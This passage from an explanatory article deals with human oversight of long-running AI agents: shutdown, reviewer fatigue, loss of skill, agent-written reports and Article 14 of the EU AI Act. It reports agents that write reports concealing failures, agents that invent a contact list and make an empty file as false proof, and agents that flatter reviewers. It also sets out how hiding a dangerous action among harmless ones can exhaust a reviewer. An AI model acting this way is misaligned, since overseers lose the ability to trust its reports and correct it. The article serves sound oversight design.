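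A full stop also has to end everything the agent started. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent that coordinates others should shut them down when it shuts down. Otherwise, a missed confirmation might stop the agent that everybody knows about but leave its helpers running.

Even rare false stops of chips could be expensive, because large training runs use many chips at once and may be unable to continue if one halts. If a run needs 10,000 chips and each chip's weekly renewal fails once in 100,000 times, at least one chip will halt in about 10% of weeks. This favours licences that chips can store in advance, although stored licences weaken the regulator's power to stop the chips.

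### When more requests make review worse

An employee who confirms the invoice agent on Monday may also have to answer requests from a dozen other agents. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates what happens when the number of requests tires the reviewer.

In the simulation, a program gives each action of a coding agent a risk score. It allows actions below a threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, its capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance reaches 20% at the 65th review.

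| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending fewer actions for review lets some dangerous ones through unseen, but it also tires the reviewer less, so they catch more of the dangerous actions they do see. Sending about two-thirds of actions is therefore safer than sending all of them.

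The reviewer in this study is simulated, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to data from people. The 64% to 72% is also no guide to real systems, because Turan classed 83 of the 125 simulated actions as needing approval or blocking, whereas dangerous actions are presumably a small minority in ordinary use. The simulated reviewer also begins with perfect attention, unlike the testers who missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

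The model also doesn't account for recovery from fatigue, and an employee who answers one prompt a week won't still be tired from the last one. It applies better to the total number of requests a person handles in a day, including those from other agents. A company could make its Monday confirmation less reliable by sending the same employee 200 routine approval requests that morning.

Someone could also exploit this by hiding one dangerous action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a cautious program sends 88% of harmless actions for review. After 50 harmless actions, the reviewer has handled 44 requests, which exceeds the capacity of 25, and misses the dangerous action about 40% of the time. A program that sends only 26% doesn't exceed the reviewer's capacity until there are about 100 harmless actions.

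Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Making agents wait for people is expensive, so managers may be tempted to raise the maximum instead. Reid and colleagues also recommend inserting known errors and measuring the share that reviewers catch, which would make raising the maximum harder to justify.

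Researchers, companies and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research also discussed approval fatigue, in which people get used to confirmation prompts and begin to approve without scrutiny. They noted that Anthropic and Perplexity had both identified it as a core vulnerability. They favoured human decisions at set points, chosen according to an action's risk and reversibility, with lighter requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

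Reviewers' approvals are poor evidence that an AI system is reliable. If reviewers had a 5% chance of catching a lasting fault at each weekly check, they would miss it at 13 consecutive checks about half the time. A company that relaxed its checks after three months without a reported fault would often be doing so because inattentive reviewers had missed one.

### Reviewers who lose the skill to judge

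Even an attentive reviewer can become worse at the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents weaken the oversight they depend on. Agents produce more intermediate output than people can follow, so people rely on shortcuts and approve without much thought. People also get less practice at the work and gradually lose the knowledge they need to recognise a mistake. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a similar problem an irony of automation, because the better a machine works, the less prepared its operator is to take over.

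Loss of skill is different from habituation. After a year of only confirming the agent's work, a clerk who used to process invoices by hand might read every line of the report and still not realise that a particular supplier never charges for delivery. Practice might help where a rest or a brighter prompt wouldn't, and Reid and colleagues recommend leaving some decisions for people to make themselves.

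The argument is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and didn't test reviewers over time. Much of their evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from older research on automation. It doesn't show how quickly somebody who reviews an agent loses skill, or whether an hour of manual work a week would prevent it.

### Reports written by the system under review

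Unlike a locomotive, an AI agent can describe its own condition in fluent sentences, and after a week of work there may be no practical alternative to a summary. If the invoice agent takes 2,000 actions a day, a weekly review covers 14,000, and reading them all at five seconds each would take more than 19 hours. The employee will instead read a report, often one written by the agent itself.

The report may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. If the report leaves out a payment, an employee who reads it carefully won't find that payment and might still confirm a faulty agent.

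Other records can mislead if the agents can write to them. Reid and colleagues describe a mid-2025 experiment in which four AI agents had to organise an event together. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. When it told another agent to look up the list, the second agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others treated the file as proof that the list was real. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A reviewer checking the report against the shared files would have found a file that seemed to support it.

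The employee therefore needs at least one record that the agent can't change, much as nuclear investigators compared operators' logs with door records. For invoices, the employee could check the bank's statement and phone a few suppliers. A separate program could pick the payments to check, so that the agent can't influence the sample.

An agent with access to the employee's computer might also be able to give the confirmation itself. It could do so without any hidden motive, for example if someone told it to clear all outstanding tasks and the Monday prompt was one of them. Reid and colleagues advise against letting agents use the login details of the people they work for. This failure becomes much less likely if the confirmation can come only from the employee's own account, on a device that the agent can't reach.

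### Influence on the reviewer

How the agent writes its reports may also affect how the reviewer judges them. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred and trusted AI models that were more likely than other people to agree with them. In other research, people gave favourable ratings to conversations with an AI model even when those conversations left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. A friendly, confident and easy-to-read weekly report could similarly get more approval than it deserves.

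Training could strengthen this effect. Developers commonly use people's judgements to train AI models. If employees approve cheerful reports more readily than awkward ones, and a developer trains on those approvals, later versions of the agent will tend to write more cheerful reports. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this kind of feedback loop, in which training reinforces poor oversight, but their warning describes a possible mechanism and isn't evidence that periodic reviews have already become worse in this way.

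The history of train pedals and interlocks doesn't help much with this problem, because a driver may stop paying attention to a horn, but the horn doesn't adapt to get a quicker response. A fixed report format, with figures from independent records, would leave the agent less room to influence the employee. Keeping approvals out of the agent's training data would stop it from learning from them how to get approved faster.

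### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

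The article concerns whether people can oversee the system and doesn't require daily or weekly confirmations. A company therefore can't comply just by collecting approvals from employees who don't understand what they are approving. But the duty to make people aware of over-reliance may not achieve much by itself. The British train drivers who cancelled warnings automatically knew they were doing it, at least well enough to report it in a survey.

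One part of the article does require confirmation by people. When certain systems identify someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. This requirement is much closer to an approval prompt than to a periodic confirmation. It also depends on the two people checking independently, which hospital nurses rarely did even when their rules required it.

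Many long-running agents will fall outside Article 14. An agent that pays invoices or edits code is not high-risk merely because it runs for months without supervision.

The requirement doesn't apply yet even to high-risk systems. It was due to apply to many of them from August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amending law that took effect on 27 July, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices.
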